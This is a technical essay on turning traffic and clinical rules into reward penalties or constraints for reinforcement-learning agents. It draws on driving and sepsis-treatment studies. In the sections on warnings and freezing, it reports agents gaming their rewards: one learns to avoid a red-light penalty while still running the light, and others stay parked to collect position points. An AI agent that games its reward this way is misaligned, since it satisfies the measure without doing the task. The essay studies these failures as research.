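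Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, rank the rules a car should follow in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit rule could measure the time spent above the limit, and a rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. The rulebook doesn't rule out any outcome in advance, so the car can always choose the least bad one.

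Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that *y* violates more. When the rules are ranked in a single list from most to least important, this gives lexicographic order, in which the car compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie.

Suppose a car will hit an obstacle at 5 m/s if it stays in lane, and will drive 20 metres across a solid line if it swerves. A penalty of 3 points for each m/s of impact speed and 1 point for each metre across the line gives 15 points for the crash and 20 for the swerve, so the car should crash under this penalty. If avoiding collisions instead ranks above staying off the line, the car should swerve however far it has to drive across the line.

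Censi and colleagues tested how much the order of the rules matters. They gave a planner a scenario in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards its car. The car was doing 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before hitting the vehicle there. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

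If rules are strictly ranked and clearance from a parked car ranks above lane keeping, the planner will leave its lane to gain even one more centimetre of clearance, until it reaches the required distance. Designers using rulebooks can soften this by leaving some rules unranked or by combining rules of equal rank in a weighted sum.

Most reward functions for driving include few traffic rules and do not rank them. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most of the work they reviewed covered only basic rules, such as staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit. They also criticize how designers combine objectives into one number.

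Someone still has to decide which rules take priority. The nuTonomy rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered only the top priority, human safety, to be settled. They thought the important priorities on safety and liability belong in regulations that follow public debate and should not be decided by engineers.

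### Getting better rules from experts

Few teams that formalise traffic law consult lawyers or court decisions. In their work on rules for intersections, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite nine earlier formalisations and say that only two used court decisions and feedback from lawyers.

One good use of experts' time is hazard analysis, in which they describe what could go wrong instead of proposing rules. Engineers go through a task step by step with prompts such as "too much", "too little" and "too late". The sepsis team found its four dangerous treatments with a method of this kind. For following distance, engineers could ask what happens if the car ahead hits a lorry and stops instantly. Its braking distance is then zero, so the safe distance at 130 km/h rises from 14 metres to 76. A lawyer would have to say whether a rule about sudden braking covers that case. Hazard analysis finds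 only the dangers that participants think of, and it may not produce exact thresholds, which is why the sepsis team settled for extreme cases.

Experts can also correct a draft formula when shown cases where it may be wrong. Scenes where two versions of a rule give different results are good ones to show them. Two cars 15 metres apart at 130 km/h pass the Munich formula and the time-to-collision test, but a German traffic lawyer would object at once. Westhofen and colleagues warn that there are too many test runs to show each one to a legal expert, so an expert's approval covers only a sample. Experts may also give different answers, since even appeal courts disagree about brief shortfalls.

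A third approach is to infer constraints from what skilled people do. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recorded traffic to score each change in a car's position and speed. Changes that human drivers often make get a low score, and the planner avoids any that score above 0.05. The researchers still wrote the hard limits by hand, including a top speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and a minimum gap of 10 metres. They report that the system never violated the learned constraint. But the learned score defines what counts as a violation, so this result doesn't show that the constraint was right.

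Human drivers also break traffic rules, and a constraint learned from their driving would allow the same violations. In the motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues checked, 37% of vehicles broke the distance rule and 22% broke the speed-limit rule. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* found that drivers violated the three-second version of the distance rule by about 10% on average.

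Recordings don't show whether a missing manoeuvre is forbidden or just wasn't needed. None of the recorded vehicles reversed on the motorway, and none had to make way for an ambulance in a traffic jam, because no jam occurred. A system that learned only from these recordings would treat both manoeuvres as equally unusual, although German law forbids the first and requires the second.

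## Choosing the size of the penalty

Once a computer can check a rule, the designer has to decide how many points to deduct for each violation. The sepsis team arrived at 30 by trial and error. A better starting point, from optimisation theory, is a penalty larger than what the agent can gain from each violation.

### The shadow price of a rule

Suppose an agent can follow either a safe policy, which earns a return of 10 points per episode and never breaks the rule, or a risky policy, which earns 20 and breaks the rule once per episode. Switching from the risky policy to the safe one lowers the return by 10 points and avoids one violation, so the shadow price of the rule is 10 points per violation. In general, the shadow price is the return the agent gives up per unit of violation it avoids, measured at the limit the rule sets.

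The agent can also mix the two. If it follows the risky policy in a share *q* of episodes, it earns 10 + 10*q* and breaks the rule *q* times per episode on average. With a penalty of *p* points per violation, its score is:

$$10 + 10q - pq = 10 + (10 - p)\,q$$

When *p* is below 10, the score rises with *q*, so the agent does best by always following the risky policy. When *p* is above 10, it does best by never following it.

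| Penalty per violation | Score of the safe policy | Score with the risky policy in a quarter of episodes | Score of the risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 9.5 | 8 |

If the expert allows 0.25 violations per episode, the best choice is the mixture in the third column, which earns 12.5 before penalties. No fixed penalty makes this mixture score higher than all the others. With a penalty of exactly 10 points, it ties with every other mixture, so training could just as well end with the policy that breaks the rule every time. Massiani, Heim and colleagues reach the same result with a similar example in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to such problems.

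The threshold depends on every policy the agent could find. Suppose there is also a careful policy that earns 16 and breaks the rule in a quarter of episodes. It earns 6 points more than the policy that never breaks the rule, or 24 points per violation, so a zero-tolerance rule needs a penalty above 24. A designer who knew only the first two policies might choose 12, and the careful policy would then score highest, at 13. If the expert allows 0.25 violations per episode, the careful policy is the right choice, and any penalty between about 5.3 and 24 selects it.

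One experiment in building control measured a shadow price directly, but designers usually don't know the shadow price before training. The policies that matter most are those that gain a lot from rare violations, which are easy to miss.

### When a large enough penalty is exact

A penalty is called exact if the best policy under the penalty is also the best policy under the constraint. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves such a result for the problem that its algorithm solves at each policy update. Its penalty applies only to the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit *d*:

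$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \kappa \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] - d\big)$$

The constrained and penalized problems have the same solutions if the penalty coefficient κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which is the rate at which the optimal return would rise if that constraint were relaxed slightly.

In the two-policy example with a limit of 0.25 and κ = 12, the score rises to 12.5 at *q* = 0.25 and then falls, so this penalty picks out the right mixture. At κ = 10, every mixture with *q* above 0.25 ties with it, so in practice κ should be larger than the multiplier. But this penalty depends on an average over many episodes, so a designer can't implement it by subtracting a fixed number of points whenever the agent breaks the rule.

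When the limit is zero, every violation is an excess, so penalising the excess is the same as penalising each violation. A fixed penalty can therefore be exact for a hard constraint, even though it fails for a limit of 0.25.

Massiani and colleagues prove that for zero-tolerance rules a finite threshold exists, and that every larger penalty also works. Their proof assumes a deterministic system with bounded rewards, in which the agent starts from a state where it can still avoid failure. They also assume that once failure becomes unavoidable, it arrives within at most *T* steps. A car that is too close to a wall to stop, for example, has not crashed yet but soon will. In discrete time, any penalty above this value is enough:

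$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

*R* is the highest reward per step after failure has become unavoidable, so the first term in the brackets is an upper bound on what the agent can collect from then until it fails. Δ is the largest immediate gain from making failure unavoidable instead of staying safe. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any safe starting point.

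The factor in front corrects for discounting. If an agent makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.9, discounting reduces the penalty for a crash two seconds away to 12% of its value, so the penalty has to be about eight times as large to compensate. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces it only to 82%.

For the insulin rule, a designer can calculate a sufficient penalty without training an agent. The penalty applies as soon as the agent gives a forbidden dose, so it isn't discounted. The reward is at most 1 per reading, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted rewards add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Withholding insulin always earns at least zero. A penalty above 100 therefore makes a forbidden dose worse than withholding insulin, whatever happens to the patient's glucose afterwards.

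The same reasoning gives a penalty of 200 points for the sepsis system, which is the difference between survival and death in its original reward. This assumes the system can tell when a dose is forbidden. If it can't tell which patients in a group meet the rule's condition, and only 5% do, the penalty has to be 20 times as large, or 4,000 points. There must also be at least one dose that the rule permits for every patient in the group.

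Chance complicates matters further, because sometimes no policy can avoid violations completely. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. For tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, they derive this penalty:

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

The first factor is the gap between the highest and lowest reward per step. *D* is the average number of steps the slowest policy takes to reach an end. *C* is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the chance of ending safely. The formula therefore divides the most reward an agent could gain by the smallest change in risk that could produce that gain.

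In one example, the agent loses 1 point per step, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. With a penalty of 1, the agent finishes with the smallest loss by going straight to the unsafe state. The formula gives a penalty of 2, and anything above that makes the agent go to the goal instead. As the agent's moves become more random, *C* approaches zero and the required penalty grows without limit.

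The formula is better used as a cautious estimate, because smaller penalties sometimes produce safe policies in the paper's own example, although the theorem also implies that they never do. Calculating *D* and *C* would require knowing how every policy behaves, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent track the highest and lowest returns it estimates for any state and use the difference between them as the penalty. They prefer the smallest sufficient penalty because larger ones slow learning.

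### Can any finite penalty encode a hard constraint?

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for controlling AI agents that use software tools, argues that in some settings no finite penalty can guarantee that the best policy obeys a hard constraint. In his example, a safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns *G* with probability 1 − ε and breaks the rule with probability ε, which costs *M* points. The risky action is better whenever:

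$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G - \varepsilon M > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}$$

However large *M* is, a small enough ε makes the risky action worth taking.

Besanson's example is consistent with the results on exact penalties, because he fixes the penalty first and then chooses a violation probability ε small enough to make it fail. In any particular problem ε is already fixed, and a penalty above *G*(1 − ε)/ε is enough. With *G* = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 9,990 points. His example therefore shows that no single penalty works for every problem, not that there is a problem in which every penalty fails. It also does not rule out every reward function that could represent a constraint, according to a note on its scope.

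When the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, some risk of a violation can remain however large the penalty is. Suppose the agent picks a number *x* between 0 and 1, earns *x* points and breaks the rule with probability *x*². With a penalty *p* of at least half a point, the best choice is *x* = 1/(2*p*), which is always above zero. A penalty of 1,000 points reduces the probability of a violation to one in four million, and a larger penalty reduces it further, but only an outright ban reduces it to zero. The shadow price in this problem rises without limit as the allowed risk approaches zero.

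A large enough penalty can make the right policy optimal for a zero-tolerance rule, and it always does when there are finitely many states and actions and some policy can avoid every violation. Besanson's example is still a useful warning about rare violations, because a designer who thinks a shortcut breaks the rule once in 1,000 attempts, when the true figure is once in 100,000, will set the penalty about 100 times too low. Even when the right policy is optimal, training may not find it.

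### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers of neural networks should state non-negotiable requirements as constraints. They begin with a problem in which no penalty weight makes the right answer even tie for best. The task is to minimize cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1.

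Take a limit of 0.5. Since cos *x* falls as *x* grows, the answer is the largest permitted value, *x* = π/6, where cos *x* is 0.87. A designer using a fixed penalty would instead minimise:

$$\cos x + c \sin x$$

For any weight *c*, this curve bulges upwards between 0 and π/2, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and breaks the limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but leaves cos *x* at 1. Even setting *c* to the Lagrange multiplier, 0.58 here, puts the minimum at π/2 and breaks the limit.

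The example applies only partly to reinforcement learning. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that, for its formulation of safe learning, varying the penalty weight traces the same trade-offs between return and risk as varying the limit on risk. An agent can choose its actions at random, which fills in the dents in the trade-off curve that cause the problem with the cosine. Randomizing does not remove ties like the one between the safe and risky policies.

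The example also leaves out a limit of zero, where the right answer is *x* = 0 and any weight above 1 gives it. A penalty on only the excess above the limit works too, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. With a limit of 0.5, its weight has to exceed about 1.73, which is three times the Lagrange multiplier. In problems of this shape, the weight needed can therefore be much larger than the multiplier.

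Their second argument is that finding a good weight takes many training runs. They trained a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 weights, most of them spread from 0.0001 to 100. None came within one percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave an average of 54%, while the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings and reached 84% accuracy, with a final weight of 1.83. They acknowledge that a finer search could have found a fixed weight that worked. But the complaint is common, and Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also write that penalty methods need careful tuning and that a badly chosen penalty leads to excessive caution or persistent violations.

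The third argument matters most for experts' rules. A constraint sets an explicit limit, so anyone who relaxes it has to change a number that others can read and dispute. With a penalty, a developer can relax the same rule by lowering a weight, which looks like ordinary tuning. If the sepsis team had used 20 points instead of 30, few clinicians reading the paper would have known whether that weakened the rules in practice. If the team had instead raised the permitted share of untreated patients from 1% to 2%, it would have been obvious that the rule was weaker.

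Ramirez and colleagues also answer five objections. They accept that penalties are better for preferences, such as keeping glucose in a target range, and that a hard limit can impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. They also accept that penalties are easy to use and often give adequate results, but reply that an adequate trade-off does not meet a non-negotiable requirement. In their timing tests, the adjustable weight made runs only about 2% to 5% longer.

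The last two objections are harder to answer. Constrained training can oscillate or fail to settle, and the method in the authors' cosine example needed extra damping to work. A policy can also meet its limit in training and break it later, as the simulated insulin agents did with new patients. The authors reply that penalties have the same weaknesses. That is fair, but writing down a limit still doesn't ensure that the policy will keep to it. A team that prefers a penalty could get much of the same accountability by publishing a maximum violation rate with the penalty and testing the finished policy against that rate.

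### The crash rates that driving rewards imply

Research on autonomous driving shows what happens when designers choose these numbers without calculating what they imply. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail, mostly with help from their authors. For nine of the ten, the team could compare the return from driving well until a crash halfway to the destination with the return from staying parked.

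Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than standing still. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, for instance, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a 1 km route, a car earns about 501 points if it crashes halfway and none if it stays parked. Another reward subtracts 50 points for a collision but more than 3,700 if the car stands still until time runs out. One of the seven came from a racing video game, and the researchers say nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads.

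For the other two rewards, they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Let *w* be the share of drives that succeed, while the rest end in a crash halfway. At the indifference point, driving and staying parked have the same expected return *G*:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = w\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-w)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful drives per crash:

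$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

Each successful drive covers the whole route and each crash covers half of it, so for a route of length *L*:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w} + 0.5\right) L$$

Suppose a successful drive earns 10 points, a crash loses 100 and staying parked earns nothing. One crash then cancels out ten successes. On a 1 km route, driving and staying parked earn the same if the car crashes once every 10.5 km, so a car that crashes every 11 km earns more by driving.

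A large penalty can still imply a very low safety standard. LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed and is about 2,300 points at its average speed. But its routes are only about 40 metres long, and completing one earns about 89 points more than staying parked. Relative to staying parked, 25 completed routes make up for one crash. The indifference point, where driving and staying parked score equally, is therefore 1.02 km per collision. For the other reward, for crossing intersections, it is 0.11 km per collision.

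None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues' estimate for such a driver works out at roughly 2,000 km per collision. Even the strictest reward, LeTS-Drive's, would score driving above not driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. To require at least 2,000 km per collision on the 1 km route, where a success is worth 10 points, a designer would need a crash penalty of about 20,000 points.

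Most of these agents drove only in simulators, and their designers had a reason to keep penalties low, since an unskilled agent that loses 20,000 points per crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Discounting, which the review's calculations leave out, can weaken penalties further. CIRL, one of the systems reviewed, deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but with γ = 0.9 and ten steps a second, a crash two seconds away counted for only 12 points.

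The indifference point also shows why "never crash" is an awkward rule to express as a penalty. Any car that moves has some chance of crashing, so a car allowed no risk would have to stay parked. The public and regulators can instead decide how much risk to accept, and the formula converts that amount into a penalty.

Nobody in the review seems to have set a penalty this way. All eight author teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned like this may suit only the algorithm, training time and situations it was tuned on. They also object in principle, since the reward is supposed to define the task and should not change to make a particular agent look better.

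One suggestion is to express every part of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip were worth $10, the penalty for a crash that killed one person would cancel out the reward from 1.16 million trips. The designer would still set a price on each violation, but other people could check where that price came from.

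Later work has changed the form of collision penalties more than the way designers choose their size. In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found many rewards, including some from 2022 and 2023, that still subtract one hand-set number for any collision, whether the car scrapes a bollard or hits a pedestrian at speed. Their review includes several of the same papers. Other designs make the penalty depend on speed or on who was hit, or penalise near misses as well. Most of the rewards simply add their terms together, and many of the rest use hand-tuned weights. None of the rewards strictly enforces a speed limit.

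The review found only one method for validating a reward as a whole, the set of checks from Knox and colleagues, which it considers hard to apply by hand. It also recommends scaling collision penalties with speed because this gives their size a clearer justification. Its example is the LeTS-Drive formula that implies a crash about every kilometre.

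## When training against a penalty produces compliance

A penalty of the right size makes a rule-abiding policy the best one available, but training may not find it. Training can instead end with a policy that still breaks the rule or one that does nothing. Research on sepsis treatment and driving includes some successes and both kinds of failure.

### Abrupt changes in vasopressor dose

Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so staff raise and lower the dose gradually. A sudden drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) checked whether a learned policy followed this practice.

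Their agent chose among five vasopressor levels, from zero to a top level whose median dose was 0.786 µg/kg/min. It earned 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if not, with smaller rewards along the way based on organ failure scores and lactate. The reward did not account for dose changes. The team tested the agent on the records of 2,160 patients it had not trained on. For 756 of them (35%), it jumped between zero and the top level in a single step. The patients' doctors had done so for 57 (2.6%).

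The team made two changes and retrained the agent, and the number fell to 170 patients (7.9%), a reduction of 77.5%. Neither change altered the reward. The first gave the agent a new input, the change in dose since the previous step. The second added a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the network:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q)^2\big] + \lambda_1 \max(|Q| - 20,\ 0) + \lambda_2 \max(|\Delta v| - 0.75,\ 0)$$

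The first term is the usual Q-learning error, and the second discourages Q estimates outside the range from −20 to 20. The third penalizes dose jumps larger than 0.75, where Δv is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one. The weight λ₂ sets the strength of this penalty.

It is hard to see how the third term could work as written. Training adjusts the network in tiny steps that follow the slope of the loss. The recommended dose is whichever level has the highest Q estimate, so a tiny step usually leaves it unchanged, and the third term gives training no slope to follow. Jia and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. They also didn't test the two changes separately, so the new input may account for much of the effect.

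The safer policy also looked less effective. Using a model fitted to the records, the team estimated the original policy's value at 10.9 points, the safer policy's at 8.07 and the doctors' at 7.16. The safer policy lost about three quarters of the original's apparent advantage over the doctors. It recommended vasopressors 24% of the time instead of 38%.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the rule originated. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers identified six hazards of vasopressors, including sudden changes. The resulting requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice". The paper considers this requirement met, although it does not define "close" and the modified policy made such jumps for three times as many patients as the doctors did.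 The cutoff of 0.75 also narrowly excludes the jump from the lowest non-zero level, with a median of 0.04, to the top level, which is a change of 0.746. But the 2020 paper reports that the modified policy's recommendations were much smoother overall, so the improvement probably did not depend only on where the cutoff fell.

### Driving agents trained on hundreds of millions of steps

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a driving agent in the CARLA simulator with an unusually simple reward. At each step the agent receives:

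$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route completed in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor *p* is 1 while the car follows a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and lower while it breaks it. A collision ends the episode and subtracts a terminal penalty *T* of 1 point.

Most of the effective penalty for a crash comes from ending the episode. A car that crashes halfway through the route loses the 50 points it could still have earned, plus the 1-point crash penalty, while one that crashes after 95% of the route loses only 6 points in total.

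This reward would fail the comparison that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier driving rewards, because crashing halfway through the route earns 49 points while staying parked earns none. It still trained a much better driver than the more complicated rewards Jaeger and colleagues tested. Knox and colleagues' comparison is between driving and parking, but during training the agent mostly chooses between better and worse ways of driving, and a crash always scores less than finishing the route cleanly.

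More training improved the agent's driving considerably. With 10 million steps, the agent completed 63% of its routes on average and had a driving score of 31 out of 100. The driving score multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with each infraction. With 300 million steps, which took a week on eight graphics processors, completion rose to 82% and the score to 64. Dividing the score by route completion suggests that infractions reduced the first agent's score by about half and the second's by about a fifth. A planner with hand-written rules scored higher, at 73, but it had advance information about which hazard was coming. Jaeger and colleagues also trained an agent for 500 million steps in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic, where it scored about 91 out of 100.

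Papers on newer systems trained with reinforcement learning report collisions directly. In *DriveZero* (2026), the driving policy's collision scores on six nuPlan tests ranged from 97.4 to 98.9 out of 100. *Apollo World* (2026) used about 712 million frames of ordinary driving and 504 million showing interactions between road users. Imitation alone left a collision rate of 1.51% on its standard test set, and reinforcement learning cut this to 0.60%. The share of runs that reached their goal rose slightly, from 81.4% to 83.4%, so the drop in collisions didn't come from failing to reach the goal more often. In scenes chosen for dense interactions, the rate of collisions involving the controlled vehicle ranged from 2.1% to 15.6%, depending on how aggressive the driving was.

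### Why rare accidents are so hard to learn from

A collision rate of 0.60% is one crash in 167 test runs. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) target a much lower accident probability, around one in a billion, and show why a penalty is unlikely to make a learning agent reach it.

Suppose an agent is learning to overtake. Its return is between −1 and 1 without an accident and −*r* with one, and accidents happen with probability *p*. Accidents therefore lower the average return by about *pr*. If *pr* is much smaller than 1, the agent can make up for them by completing a few more overtakes. To keep the probability of an accident at *p* or below, the penalty *r* has to be much larger than 1/*p*.

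A penalty that large makes the return extremely variable. The variance of the return *R* is the average of *R*² minus the square of the average of *R*. Accidents alone contribute *pr*² to the average of *R*², and other episodes can only add to it. The average of *R* can't be further from zero than *pr* + (1 − *p*), because ordinary returns are never larger than 1 in size. It follows that:

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \ \ge\ p r^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \ \approx\ p r^2$$

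If the accident probability *p* is one in a million and the penalty is 10 million points, or ten times 1/*p*, the first term is 100 million and the second is 121, so the variance is about 100 million. Without accidents, the variance would be at most 1.

The standard deviation of the return is then 10,000 points, while a perfect overtake earns 1 point. The agent would need about 10 billion episodes to estimate the average return with a standard error of 0.1, compared with 100 if there were no accidents.

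The agent updates its policy after each batch of episodes. With 10,000 episodes per batch, 99% of batches contain no accident, and from those the agent learns only that bolder overtaking increases its reward. When a batch does contain an accident, its average return drops by about 1,000 points. A basic policy-gradient method then makes every action in the episode with the accident less likely, including the harmless ones. In the merging task that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe, an episode has about 250 decisions.

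Accidents are also too rare to learn from, whatever the size of the penalty. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per episode would have about one accident in the 300 million steps used for *CaRL*, which is 1.2 million episodes at 250 decisions each.

The usual ways of reducing variance don't solve this problem. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the normal return, lets the agent learn only from differences, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline then becomes just as hard to estimate. Dividing all rewards by 10 million would reduce the variance, but it would shrink the reward for overtaking by the same factor. Capping the penalty would also reduce the variance, but the penalty would then be smaller than the safety target requires.

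The result is less discouraging for an agent that still crashes often. If it crashes in one of every ten episodes and the penalty is 100 points, the standard deviation is about 30, and a batch of 10,000 episodes contains about 1,000 crashes, which gives the agent plenty to learn from. As the agent improves, crashes become rarer and each batch contains less information about how to avoid them, so the last reductions in risk are the hardest to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that the hard safety limits belong in a separate planner that does not learn.

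Another response is to have the agent replay rare events more often. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, store past experience and train on high-risk moments more frequently. They also set a limit on ethical risk instead of using a fixed penalty. Replaying an event lets the agent learn more from it, but the event has to happen at least once. Unless the training method corrects for the extra replays, the agent also learns as if accidents were more common than they are.

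### Agents that learn to stay parked

A large penalty can also discourage the agent from driving at all, because it crashes on almost every drive at the start of training. Suppose it typically covers 3% of a route before crashing. With the *CaRL* reward, it earns 3 points and loses 1, so driving scores better than staying parked. With a terminal penalty of 100 points, it would lose a net 97 points by driving and nothing by staying parked. It would soon learn to stay parked, and then couldn't discover that completing a route earns 100 points. Jaeger and colleagues keep the terminal penalty small for this reason.

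How large a penalty an agent can tolerate depends on how well it already drives. The indifference point between driving and parking gives the limit. At 10 points per completed drive, an agent that completes a share *w* of its drives does better by driving as long as the crash penalty *P* meets this condition:

$$P < \frac{10\,w}{1-w}$$

| Share of drives completed | Largest penalty at which driving still beats parking |
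|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 990 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 |
| 99.95% | 19,990 |

Knox and colleagues suggested starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves, which means moving down this table. The penalty in the last row is close to the 20,000 points needed to match their estimate for a drunk teenage driver on a 1 km route. An agent trained on that penalty will freeze unless it already crashes less than once in 2,000 drives. Variance is a problem again at that crash rate, because the standard deviation is about 450 points and the reward for the task is 10 points.

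An agent that learns to drive by imitation before reinforcement learning skips the stage where parking earns more reward than driving, because it already drives reasonably well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained their merging policy on recorded human driving, and *Apollo World* also used imitation first. However, the agent also learns any mistakes in the driving it imitates.

A third remedy is to warn the agent before anything goes wrong. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty for leaving the road gives continuous guidance, whereas the collision penalty arrives only once, at impact, because the simulator then removes the car.

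Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, use time to collision as a warning. Once it falls to two seconds or less, the reward includes the following term, multiplied by 2:

$$f(\tau) = \ln\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)$$

The term is zero at two seconds, −0.69 at one second and −3.0 at a tenth of a second, so the agent can learn that it is getting into danger without crashing.

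Warnings can sometimes replace the collision penalty. In one experiment, *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed the penalty and trained agents only on its other rewards, which draw on a model that interprets images. Its agent had the lowest rate of extreme collisions among the methods compared without a collision penalty, but two others matched or beat it at navigation.

But a warning is another rule that someone has to write, and it can be wrong. Braoui and colleagues first penalised their agent if it had not braked by a fixed distance from a red light or a pedestrian crossing, and the car stopped too early. When they shortened the distance, the agent learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rule. They solved this by placing a virtual stationary vehicle at the stop line, so that the agent could treat a red light like a car in front. To discourage freezing, they also penalised needless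 stops by the same amount as running a red light or failing to yield at a crossing, although traffic authorities would consider a needless stop less serious.

Detailed rewards can also make an agent freeze. Jaeger and colleagues tested a popular CARLA reward that gives points for speed, position and direction. When they averaged each update over 256 steps, the agent scored 34. With 1,024 steps, the score fell to 2, because on many routes the agent had learned not to drive. A stationary car can still earn the points for position and direction. Their simpler reward scored only 21 with 256 steps, but 38 with 1,024.

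### Averaging over many rules

When a car has to follow several rules at once, the designer must also decide how to combine them. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) combines them by averaging. Its model takes a camera image and a text description and chooses throttle and steering. The model first learned by imitating an automated driver in CARLA, and was then trained on three rules from Britain's Highway Code covering safe speed, following distance, and priority for pedestrians and cyclists.

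For each scene, the model proposes four actions. A program predicts where each action would take the car a moment later, then scores each applicable rule 1 if the car would follow it and −1 if not. Each action's reward is the average of these scores, plus a bonus of up to 0.05 for the share of rules followed, minus the squared difference between the action and the automated driver's.

When all three rules apply, a car that fails to give way to a pedestrian but follows the other two rules scores 0.37 before the last term, while a car that gives way but drives too fast and too close to the vehicle ahead scores −0.32. The average gives the pedestrian rule the same weight as each of the other two.

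This did little harm in the study, probably because slowing down helps with all three rules and they rarely conflict. It would matter more with a longer list. If 20 rules applied, failing to give way would lower the reward by only about 0.10, as much as setting the throttle about a third of its range away from the automated driver's setting. A ranked list of rules, like the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, would avoid this problem.

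Averages can also mislead readers. After imitation alone, the model passed 92.9% of its rule checks but failed the priority rule every time that rule applied. The average was still high because the priority rule accounted for only a small share of the checks.

Training on the rules fixed this failure. With the best of three training methods, the overall pass rate rose to 97.6% and violations of the priority rule fell to zero. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. The average score for following distance rose only from 0.75 to 0.80, which means the model still broke that rule in about 10% of the frames where it applied. In a separate experiment in the paper, the rate was 5.9%.

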